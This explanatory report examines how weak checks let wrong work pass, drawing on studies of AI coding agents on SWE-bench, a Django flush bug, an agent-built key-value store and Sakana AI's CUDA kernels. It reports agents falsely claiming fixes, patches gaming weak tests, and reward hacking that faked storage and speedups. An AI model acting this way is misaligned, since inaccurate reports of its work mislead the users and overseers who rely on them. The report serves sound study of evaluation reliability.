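# How people and AI agents mistake weak checks for full verification

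## What a passing check shows

A check is any procedure that returns pass or fail on a piece of work, such as a compiler, test, proof checker or automated grader. People rely on checks because nobody can read every line of a large program and foresee all it will do. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that read files, edit code and run commands to carry out a task, rely on them too. A check is weak when much wrong work can pass it. This report is about the mistake people and agents make when they treat work as correct because it passed a weak check. Most of the evidence comes from software, where someone can run further tests afterwards to find out whether the work was right.

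### A repair that passed for the wrong reason

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a terminal command called `migrate` that changes the structure of a database. This can take a long time. Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that `migrate` printed its opening lines, then nothing while it changed the database, and then the rest of its messages at the end.

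The cause was buffering. A program that writes text often collects it in memory first and passes it on in batches, which is faster. The documentation of Python's *io* module describes this behaviour and the remedy, a `flush` method that sends on whatever the buffer holds. Django wraps the terminal's output in its own object, and flushing that wrapper did nothing. A user who had filed an earlier ticket with Django traced the fault to an empty method that the wrapper inherited from Python, and proposed replacing it with two lines of code that flush the underlying output.

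To test such a fix, a programmer has to find out whether a flush of the wrapper reaches the output underneath. The usual tool is a mock object, which stands in for a real part of the program and records how the rest of the program uses it. In Python's *unittest.mock*, the standard library for this purpose, every mock has a yes-or-no attribute, `called`. It turns true at the first call and stays true until someone runs `reset_mock()`. Django's test put a mock in place of the underlying flush and then, in simplified form, did this:

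```
wrapper.write("Working...")
wrapper.flush()
wrapper.write("OK")
assert mock_flush.called
```

The last line is the assertion, the condition that must hold for the test to pass.

In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) had two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, attempt this repair as coding agents, each under two conditions. Devstral wrote a flush method that forwards the call, as Django's own developers had done. Both times, Qwen left the wrapper's flush unchanged and instead added a call to the underlying flush inside `write`. Qwen's patch still passes the test because two writes have each flushed the output before the program reaches the assertion, so `called` is true and would be true even if the middle line were missing. The patch also passed every additional official test Gao had selected, and in both runs the agent declared the bug fixed.

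Gao traced where each flush came from. On Qwen's patch, both came from the writes and none from the explicit flush. A changed version of the test, which clears the mock's record after the first write and then flushes, fails on Qwen's patch and passes on the others. Gao also tried an output object that can write but has no flush method. Django accepted such objects before, but with Qwen's patch `write` calls the missing method and the program raises an error.

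| Version of the code | Django's test | Flushes from the explicit-flush line | Explicit flush after a reset | Output object without a flush method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | 0 | fail | pass |
| Official fix | pass | 1 | pass | pass |
| Qwen (both runs) | pass | 0 | fail | fail |
| Devstral (both runs) | pass | 1 | pass | pass |

Qwen's patch may well have cured the symptom for someone in Riccardi's position, since a program that flushes at every write has little left to flush afterwards. But the explicit flush named in the bug report still does nothing, and output objects that used to work now crash. The agent concluded that an explicit flush works from a test that showed only that *something* had flushed the output by the end.

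The test was weaker still. Gao had expected to see one underlying flush for the official fix and saw two. The second flush most likely came from Python, which closes a stream when a program has finished with it, and closing a stream flushes it. As a result, the official fix still passes when the explicit flush is deleted from the test, even though the test was meant to examine that flush. When Gao also bypassed the wrapper's writes and kept the wrapper alive, so that Python could not clean it up, the same assertion failed.

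Another task in Gao's study ended with no verdict. It concerned pytest, a program that finds and runs Python tests. pytest's replacement for the standard output is a text stream, but its mode label contained the letter "b", for binary. *Merge pull request #5262 from asottile/mode_non_binary* (Hahler, 2019) fixed this by removing the letter. Qwen edited a neighbouring function and deleted its return value. pytest runs that function at startup, so it crashed before reaching any of the four tests Gao had chosen.

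Gao recorded all four results as unknown rather than fail, and a further experiment shows why the distinction matters. Restoring the deleted return value, while leaving the rest of Qwen's edit unchanged, let pytest start normally. Three tests then passed, and the one for the reported bug failed. The bug was still there, but the crash had given no information about it. Qwen did not claim to have finished in this run.

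In a separate Django task, Devstral did report a fix, although both requested test suites had ended without a verdict. It had added a name it never imported to a function that the test runner needs at startup. When Gao used the original function for startup only and then restored the edited one, the two target tests ran and failed. A *false success* is a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts.

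### What each kind of check examines

Work is correct if it meets its *specification*, which is what the work must do. The specification may be written down or exist only as an intention. No check in common use examines all of it, so wrong work can pass a check. This is called a *false pass*.

Compilation is a narrow check, though it can feel broad to a programmer after an hour of fixing errors. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A linter checks the same code for constructions that are legal but suspicious. *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978) describes the program that gave linters their name. C compilers of the time did little checking across separately compiled files, partly for speed, and lint ran a slower check that the files were consistent with each other. It also flagged oddities, such as a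 test for whether a number is negative when its type rules out negative values.

Johnson acknowledged that a clean result from lint had limits. Whether a program ever reaches its exit command can depend on its input, and no general procedure can decide this for every program, so lint used approximations. Johnson also left out some warnings on purpose, because users stop believing a tool whose messages seldom point to real bugs. He had even seen "working" programs use the result of a function that returned none, because the right value happened to be where the machine looks for results. Compilers and linters also have no information about what a program is meant to do, so an invoice program that adds a discount instead of subtracting it can compile and lint without a single message.

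A test runs a program and checks its output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles (2026)*, a literature review, divides a test into an input, the program under test, the output and the *oracle*, which decides whether the output is right. The review's example is a leap-year function that returns false for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Each test checks one input, and only for errors its oracle can detect. A function that leaves out the 400-year exception gives the right answer for 2024 and 1900 but the wrong one for 2000.

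A test suite covers more inputs, but never nearly all of them. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra describes a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of those multiplications in its working life, but its users want all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need. Testing the circuit from outside only samples its inputs, and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left.

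Programmers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives an example of a fault that coverage doesn't reveal. A function should return true when two intervals touch without overlapping. Its test tries 0–10 with 10–20, which touch, and 0–10 with 5–20, which overlap. If the programmer writes "ends at or before the start of the other" instead of "ends exactly at the start of the other", both cases still pass. A third pair, 0–10 with 15–20, exposes the fault but runs no new branches, so coverage doesn't change.

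Rahman and colleagues then measured the gap in eleven open-source Java projects. They reversed one decision at a time and reran the tests that reached it. This is similar to testing with *mutants*, copies of a program that each contain one small planted fault. No test failed for 18% of the branch outcomes that the suites covered. That figure somewhat overstates the weaknesses in the tests, because in a sample of 22 such outcomes, about a third of the changes didn't affect the program's results, so there was nothing for a test to catch. Half could be caught only with a new input, not with a stricter assertion on the old ones.

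A *grader* gives a verdict on finished work. It may be a person with a marking scheme, an AI model that reads the work, or a program that runs tests. SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports that researchers use to compare coding agents, grades by running tests. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code and submits a patch, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The agent can't shape its patch to fit these *hidden tests*, but they still cover only a sample of inputs, and somebody had to write the oracles that decide whether each output is correct.

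A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This lets a check cover every case instead of a sample. Working by hand, Dijkstra proved that a short loop finds the first value in a sequence that meets a given condition, for any sequence that contains such a value. He reasoned from the loop's structure, without running it. The proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. If that statement leaves out part of what the user wanted, the proof doesn't cover that part.

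### Three errors in reading a pass

The most basic error is counting a check that never ran. In Gao's study, a helper script that runs JavaScript tests could report that all tests were clean even though npm, the tool it needed to run them, was missing and no test had started. Gao removed npm deliberately, so the case shows that the error can happen, but not how often. The remedy is a record of what ran. pytest's *Exit codes* provide part of that record. A code of 0 means that all tests passed and 1 means that some failed, with separate codes for an interruption, an internal error and a run that found no tests. An agent that only searches the output for the word "failed" misses these distinctions.

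A check can also run properly but test the wrong property. Xu and Wu give a made-up example of an agent repairing a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales, the regional conventions for writing dates. The agent edits the routine, writes a test that the result is text, and sees the test pass. The test would have passed before the edit too, because the routine always returned text. The agent did perform *self-verification*, which means checking its own work before declaring it finished, but it didn't test whether the routine now handles locales correctly.

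Xu and Wu propose running the same check on the original, faulty code. If it passes there too, the pass is not evidence that the bug is fixed. They replayed the checks that an agent chose for itself across 110 repair tasks. Of the 2,548 passing checks that allowed a comparison, 46.0% did not distinguish the repaired code from the broken code. Many of these could still show that the patch had not broken something else, but not that it had fixed the bug, which is what the agent was about to claim.

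Replaying would not have caught Qwen's faulty flush patch. Django's test fails on the original code and passes on both Qwen's patch and the official fix, as it would if the patch were correct. Devstral's correct patch gives the same results. As Gao points out, no one could distinguish the two patches from these results alone. Telling them apart requires a test of the explicit flush itself.

The remaining error is to treat one part of the requirement as all of it. In another of Gao's Django tasks, Qwen fixed how Django sorts certain records by key in descending order. Both requested test suites and all six final checks passed. But the edit also deleted a return value that Django uses when it sorts records by a related record. According to Django's documentation, that sort should follow the related record's default order. Gao built a case with two records, one with key 1 and rating 1, the other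 with key 2 and rating 9, and a default order that puts the highest rating first. The original code picks the second record, but Qwen's version picks the first because it now sorts by key. If the ratings are swapped, both versions pick the first record and the fault doesn't show. Django already had tests that catch the fault, but they were not among the checks that decided whether the repair was complete.

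Gao chose tasks in which these mechanisms were likely to appear, including 31 in the main set of repairs, so the study doesn't show how common the mechanisms are in ordinary work.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass is rarely worthless and rarely conclusive, and a little arithmetic puts a number on the space between. Let *p* be the share of work that is correct before anyone checks it, and *s* the share of correct work that passes the check. Let *d* be the *detection rate*, the share of wrong work that the check rejects. Correct work that passes then makes up *ps* of the total, and false passes make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The *pass reliability*, the share of passing work that is correct, is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

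pass reliability = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to checks. In an invented example, an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct (*p* = 0.6). The test suite passes all the correct ones (*s* = 1) and rejects half of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.5). Eighty patches pass, 60 correct and 20 wrong, so the pass reliability is 60/80, or 0.75. That is higher than the 0.6 before testing, but one accepted patch in four is still wrong.

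A second check that also rejects half of the wrong patches removes 10 of the 20 false passes if it is independent of the first, meaning that a wrong patch that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong patch to pass the second. Pass reliability then rises to 60/70, about 0.86. If the second check misses exactly the same faults as the first, all 20 pass again and reliability stays at 0.75, even though the developer now sees two passes instead of one. Real pairs of checks usually fall somewhere in between. The additional official tests that Qwen's flush patch passed did not help distinguish it from Devstral's, but one short test with a reset in the right place did. An author who has misread the request can easily write a test with the same misreading in it, which is a reason to use an *independent verifier*, a person or agent who tests the work without having seen how its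 author reasoned or tested.

A pass is evidence of correctness only if correct work passes more often than wrong work, that is, if *s* is greater than 1 − *d*. A check that passes half of the correct work and half of the wrong work provides no evidence, however strict it seems. A pass is also less reliable when less of the work is correct to begin with. With *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the same suite gives a pass reliability of about 0.95 when 90% of the patches are correct to begin with, but only 0.33 when 20% are (again with invented numbers). If a team applies the same tests to harder tasks, a pass may therefore become much less reliable.

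The detection rate *d* also depends on which wrong work the check receives. If an agent can see a test and keeps editing its work until the test passes, the edits may well improve the work, which raises *p*. But all the work the agent then hands in passes that test, right or wrong, so *d* is zero for the finished work, and running the same test again adds no evidence that the work is right.

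## Software patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Well before language models could program, researchers in a field called automated program repair were building tools that edit code until its tests pass.

### Repairs that deleted the feature

A *generate-and-validate* repair system starts with a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It produces many small edits, runs the suite on each edited copy, and accepts an edit if every test passes. GenProg, a well-known example, searched for edits using genetic programming, which keeps the more successful candidates and varies them further.

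Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each" in the title of a 2012 paper. The re-examination separated two standards that such a count doesn't distinguish. A patch is *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite. It is *correct* if it actually repairs the program, including for inputs outside the test suite.

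Most of the reported patches were not even plausible, because they gave wrong outputs on the test suite's own inputs. Errors in the evaluation software had let them through. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were also incorrect, and Qi and colleagues showed that each of these was equivalent to a single edit that deletes functionality.

An automated repair system can pass weak tests by deleting code instead of fixing it. Suppose an image-resizing program crashes on a damaged file, and the failing test checks only that the program finishes without crashing. Removing the resizing step would pass this test. If no other test checks the resized image, the whole suite passes and the system reports the bug as fixed, even though the program no longer resizes images.

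Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality. It found at least as many plausible patches as the three earlier systems, and a larger number of correct ones. Because Kali did as well as tools that can write new code, those tools' success on the tests is poor evidence that they can fix bugs.

Another weakness of earlier evaluations was that researchers graded repairs with the same tests that had guided the search for them. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues graded repairs with an independent test suite instead. They used students' answers to introductory C programming assignments. Each assignment came with two suites, one written by the course instructor and one generated by a tool to cover every branch of a model solution. A repair system could work from one suite, and the other showed how well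 its repair did on tests the system had not used.

Many repairs passed the tests used to build them but failed others, a problem called overfitting. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break other tests as to fix them. But Smith and colleagues also found that novice programmers overfit, and that the tools did no worse than the novices.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

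SWE-bench improves on this arrangement by grading with hidden tests. The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a *pull request* (a proposed change to a project's code) that resolved a reported issue and included tests. Researchers call the developers' own change the *gold patch*.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task in the benchmark has two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, and are meant to catch patches that break something else. An agent solves a task only if its patch passes every test in both groups. Its *resolution rate* is the share of tasks it solves.

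A wrong repair can still pass both groups of tests, because the developers wrote them to confirm the change they had just made and had no reason to foresee the mistakes of thirty different agents.

In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a subset of SWE-bench checked by people. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 tasks were kept. The reviewers looked for vague descriptions and tests that would reject valid fixes. In the previous section's terms, they were trying to raise *s*, the share of correct work that passes, but not the detection rate *d*, which is the source of most of the problems described below.

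### What closer inspection found

Two months later, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported an early audit of 251 patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from SWE-agent, a leading agent of the time, running on GPT-4. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' own fix. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests. Of those 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. One incomplete patch for Django did not handle the error raised when a thread has no event loop, the mechanism that schedules asynchronous work.

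In another 82 cases the issue report or its comments contained the solution, so the agent could have copied it. That left 91 patches that the researchers accepted as real solutions, which is 3.97% of the 2,294 tasks, against an official resolution rate of 12.47%. (One passage of the paper gives 5.49% instead, which doesn't fit these counts.)

Weak tests explain only 3.4 points of the 8.5-point drop. Leaked solutions explain another 3.6. The remaining 1.5 points come from 35 patches that the results file listed as resolved, although the logs did not confirm that every test had passed.

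Some of the human judgements are open to dispute too. In the paper's example of an incorrect fix, the task was to make it possible to iterate backwards through a Django set that preserves the order of its elements. The developers reversed the dictionary that holds the elements, and the agent reversed that dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues say the outputs are entirely different. But in current versions of Python, reversing a dictionary means going through its keys backwards, so the two patches should behave the same way.

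In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of a project's test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the gold patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and it failed a test of the function that decodes that format, which was in a test file the benchmark didn't run.

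Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for errors that no existing test would catch. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch, and has the model write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version to exclude tests with unstable results. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

A patch for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows one such difference. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points for having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error, and the tests passed. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejects that point, but the agent's version creates it. The agent's patch resembles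 GenProg's, except that it disabled one safety check rather than a whole feature.

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, because developers often make choices that the issue never asked for. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the divergent patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else.

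This gives an estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflates the resolution rates by around six percentage points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and if all of them were, the share would be around 30%. Better tests cannot resolve much of this uncertainty when the issue description is too vague to define the right behaviour.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for all of SWE-bench Verified. Their system works in two stages, both using a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiment).

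In the coverage stage, the model reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes additional tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system finds nearby lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

In the mutation stage, the model writes altered versions of the gold patch that still pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong version also passes the new tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the test it failed.

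Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that the leaderboard's top 30 agents had written and that had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. At least one patch failed for 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' resolution rates fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and the best agent's rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The model's initial tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Raising coverage increased the number to only 198, which is consistent with what Rahman and colleagues found in their Java projects. The planted faults then increased it to 251.

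How many of the 2,184 patches are wrong depends on how closely a correct patch has to match the gold patch's behaviour. In one Django task, the new code passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left this out and passed because the original test used a password that was already text, but they fail if the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. Their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, though, and someone stricter about calling a patch wrong might have put these among Wang and colleagues' undecided cases.

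Yu and colleagues also inspected their tests by hand and found that 53 tasks still had some tests that required behaviour specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or about 15% of the patches.

| Audit | Passing patches | Method | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 | Comparison with the gold patch by hand | 31% |
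| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All developer tests, generated tests, a sample by hand | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | Strengthened tests | 20%, or 15% without the 53 tasks |

The audits cover different agents and use different standards, so the table doesn't show a trend. Taken at face value, the pass reliability of these tests is between 0.7 and 0.9. That may be tolerable for a benchmark, but a company that merged every passing patch into its product would add one wrong patch for every three to ten it accepted.

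### Whether the rankings survive

People who use a leaderboard to choose between agents may not mind inflated scores, because the order is still right if weak tests add the same amount to every score. Yu and colleagues' results support this in part. The old and new rankings of the 30 agents had a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. This is a fairly hard test, because only 2.4 points separated the first five agents.

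But people most need a ranking when agents' scores are close. The leading agent lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth place, while the runner-up lost 12.0 and moved up to first. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' results, one agent's lead over another shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 when every patch that behaved differently from the gold patch was removed. The original tests seem good enough to tell a strong agent from a much weaker one, but unreliable for ranking agents with similar scores.

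Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages, was much harder for agents at the time. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on the easier benchmark.

### Patches that maintainers would not accept

A patch can do what the issue asked and still be unfit for use. In an August 2025 study, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could merge (accept into its main code) without substantial further work.

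Four of the 15 patches passed all the hidden tests. One of the four still lacked part of its core function, and all four came without adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had linting, formatting or type problems, nearly the same share as among the patches that failed the hidden tests (8 of 11). The sample is tiny, but it suggests that passing the tests gave little information about whether a patch had these problems. METR estimated that the four patches needed an average of 26 minutes of repair each, while the human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. Patches like these are still useful if someone knows they need repair.

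METR had judged those patches itself. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 gold patches that their projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for this baseline, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's score.

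Some passing patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, so the study doesn't show that half of all passing patches were wrong. Others broke other code or failed to fix the issue, errors that the tests were supposed to catch. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Still, the study does show that an agent that scores 60% can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

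### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI's 2026 review examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for its model, this rate doesn't represent the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

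The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. One task for pylint, a Python linter, was to show type hints in diagrams. The gold patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the test file imports a function of that name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function gets an import error before any tests run.

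Other tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues in the same function, and its tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

METR's maintainers found this problem much less often. They reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests *could* reject a correct solution, focusing on difficult tasks, while METR counted how often the tests had done so in a small sample.

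An agent's score can be accurate even when the tests misjudge individual patches, because false passes and false rejections can cancel out. For example, if 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 10 correct patches and pass 10 wrong ones, the agent still gets the correct score of 60%, even though the tests misjudged 20 patches.

### Where the benchmark stands

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks whose tests were so strict that reviewers considered the tasks almost impossible to solve from the description. One Django task required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1, which it had evidently learned in training. The patch passed and may well have been correct, but passing was weak evidence of how the model would do on an unfamiliar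 bug.

OpenAI probed further and got details of the original tasks or fixes out of every model it tested, including models from Anthropic and Google. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, recommended that other developers do the same, and suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after five months. The best scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. Many of the faults were again over-strict tests and missing requirements. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, while an automated review put that share at 4.1%. Tests that check too little seem harder to notice,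 perhaps because nobody complains when a patch passes.

Both benchmarks are still in use. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but runs it on 484 of the 500 tasks. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that laboratories still publish such scores with footnotes about memorised tasks. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.7, as did OpenAI for GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro before its audit.

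Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail. It would record what reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and what the benchmark's makers did about leaked solutions. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Outsiders can't yet do this with OpenAI's two audits, because the company published its overall findings without the labels for individual tasks.

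## A faster database that passed its tests without storing data

SWE-bench agents never see the tests that grade them, but many other agents can run the check that grades them as often as they like while they revise their work to improve its score.

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client program saves a value under a key, such as an address under a customer number, and later uses the key to get the value back. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a whole key-value store tailored to one pattern of use. One agent plans a design and another writes the code. Jitskit then runs correctness tests and measures throughput, the number of operations per second, and the agents use the results to plan the next version.

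In one run, after about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold, and the database still passed its correctness tests. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a short seed. The new database kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read.

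The recomputed values matched the originals byte for byte, so the tests passed. The store was fast because everything it kept fitted in memory. One workload in the paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB, so a store that holds the values has to fetch many of them from disk. Seeds for that many keys take only 4 GB.

The tests showed only that the store returned the right bytes for values it could predict. It would have lost any real customer's address, even though the tests seemed to show that it kept whatever a client gave it. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on Jitskit, recounted the case at the AI Conference, as Lorica reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (2026).

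### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use the store to explain two reasons why a program can pass its checks and fail in use. There is a *requirement gap* when the written requirements leave out or distort something that people want, and a *model gap* when a check assumes conditions that differ from those in production. ("Model" here means a description of the program's surroundings, not a language model.)

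In their account, the store had both problems. Nobody had written down that it must keep arbitrary values, because that seemed too obvious to state, and the benchmark's values were predictable in a way that real ones are not. Unpredictable test values would defeat this shortcut, but the requirement would still be missing from the specification. If someone added the requirement but kept the same test values, the tests still couldn't distinguish a stored value from a recomputed one.

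It is unclear whether the requirements had a gap. An example specification in Liu and colleagues' paper includes the rule that a read returns the last value written. A store that recomputes values breaks this rule as soon as a client saves something unpredictable. If the agents had that rule during this run, only the test data was at fault.

Other faults fit the two categories more clearly. Each performance run lasted 30 seconds, too short for the logs to fill up, so none of the finished stores reclaimed space from old data. Several would eventually reach a fixed size and shut down, and one silently overwrote old keys. These faults are model gaps. When a specification gave only one value size, the agents built stores that cut off longer values. This is a requirement gap, because nobody had written that sizes might vary.

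Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness into test values and checking that data survives a restart. Jitskit also has an auditor, an agent that periodically reads the code and writes new tests when it finds a shortcut. On a workload recorded at Meta, the auditor found a store that worked only because the keys formed a dense range of whole numbers. The auditor wrote a test that scrambled the keys, and the store failed it. The replacement, which didn't rely on that key pattern, was 17% slower.

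Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed for a program used in a changing world, because any list of conditions, however long, may leave something out. They recommend releasing programs to a few users first, monitoring them, and using failures to correct the requirements and the tests. Very limited problems are an exception. If an 8-bit adder only has to produce correct sums, an engineer can write down that requirement and check every possible input.

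### Why searching against a check weakens it

Repeated attempts can make a pass less reliable even if the tests stay the same. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. On 50 easy ones, every attempt is correct and passes. On 50 hard ones, every attempt is wrong, and the tests reject 90% of wrong attempts. If the agent tries each task once, 50 correct attempts and 5 wrong ones pass, so the pass reliability is 50/55, or 0.91.

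If the agent can try each task up to 20 times and stops at the first pass, the chance that the tests reject all 20 wrong attempts at a hard task is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. About 44 of the hard tasks therefore end in a false pass. Pass reliability falls to 50/94, or 0.53, although the tests still reject 90% of the wrong attempts.

This happens because the tasks differ in difficulty. Agents finish easy tasks quickly and spend their retries on hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, retries would add correct and false passes in the same proportion, and reliability would stay the same.

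Real attempts also aren't independent because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, an agent can use each error message and score to fit its next attempt more closely to the check. If the aim is the highest score rather than just a pass, a shortcut may also score higher than every honest attempt, as it did in the key-value store. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the search settles on work that scores well by exploiting something the check leaves out, which can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

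### The AI CUDA Engineer

People can also announce the results of such a search before establishing that the results are correct. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. In its report, the company said the system had optimised 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times and some of at least 50 times. In its announcement, it cited speedups as high as 10 to 100 times.

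Some of the kernels were bogus. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation, which a Twitter user exposed after examining some of the kernels. Passing the evaluation did not establish that these kernels produced the right output, so they may have been faster only because they skipped the work.

Sakana AI issued a correction, which the technology site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologized to readers for its oversight and said that its system could find other exploits in the benchmark, that it had since made the evaluation more robust, and that it would revise its paper and results.

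The largest speedups in a list like this deserve the most suspicion. A program that skips a computation can be faster than any program that performs it, so false passes tend to rank near the top. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark Sakana AI had used, includes guidance on checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible.

Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), introduced a stricter benchmark with more varied test conditions. Other researchers still screen the company's archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest kernel marked correct for each of 59 problems, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

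### Measuring the gap with hidden tests

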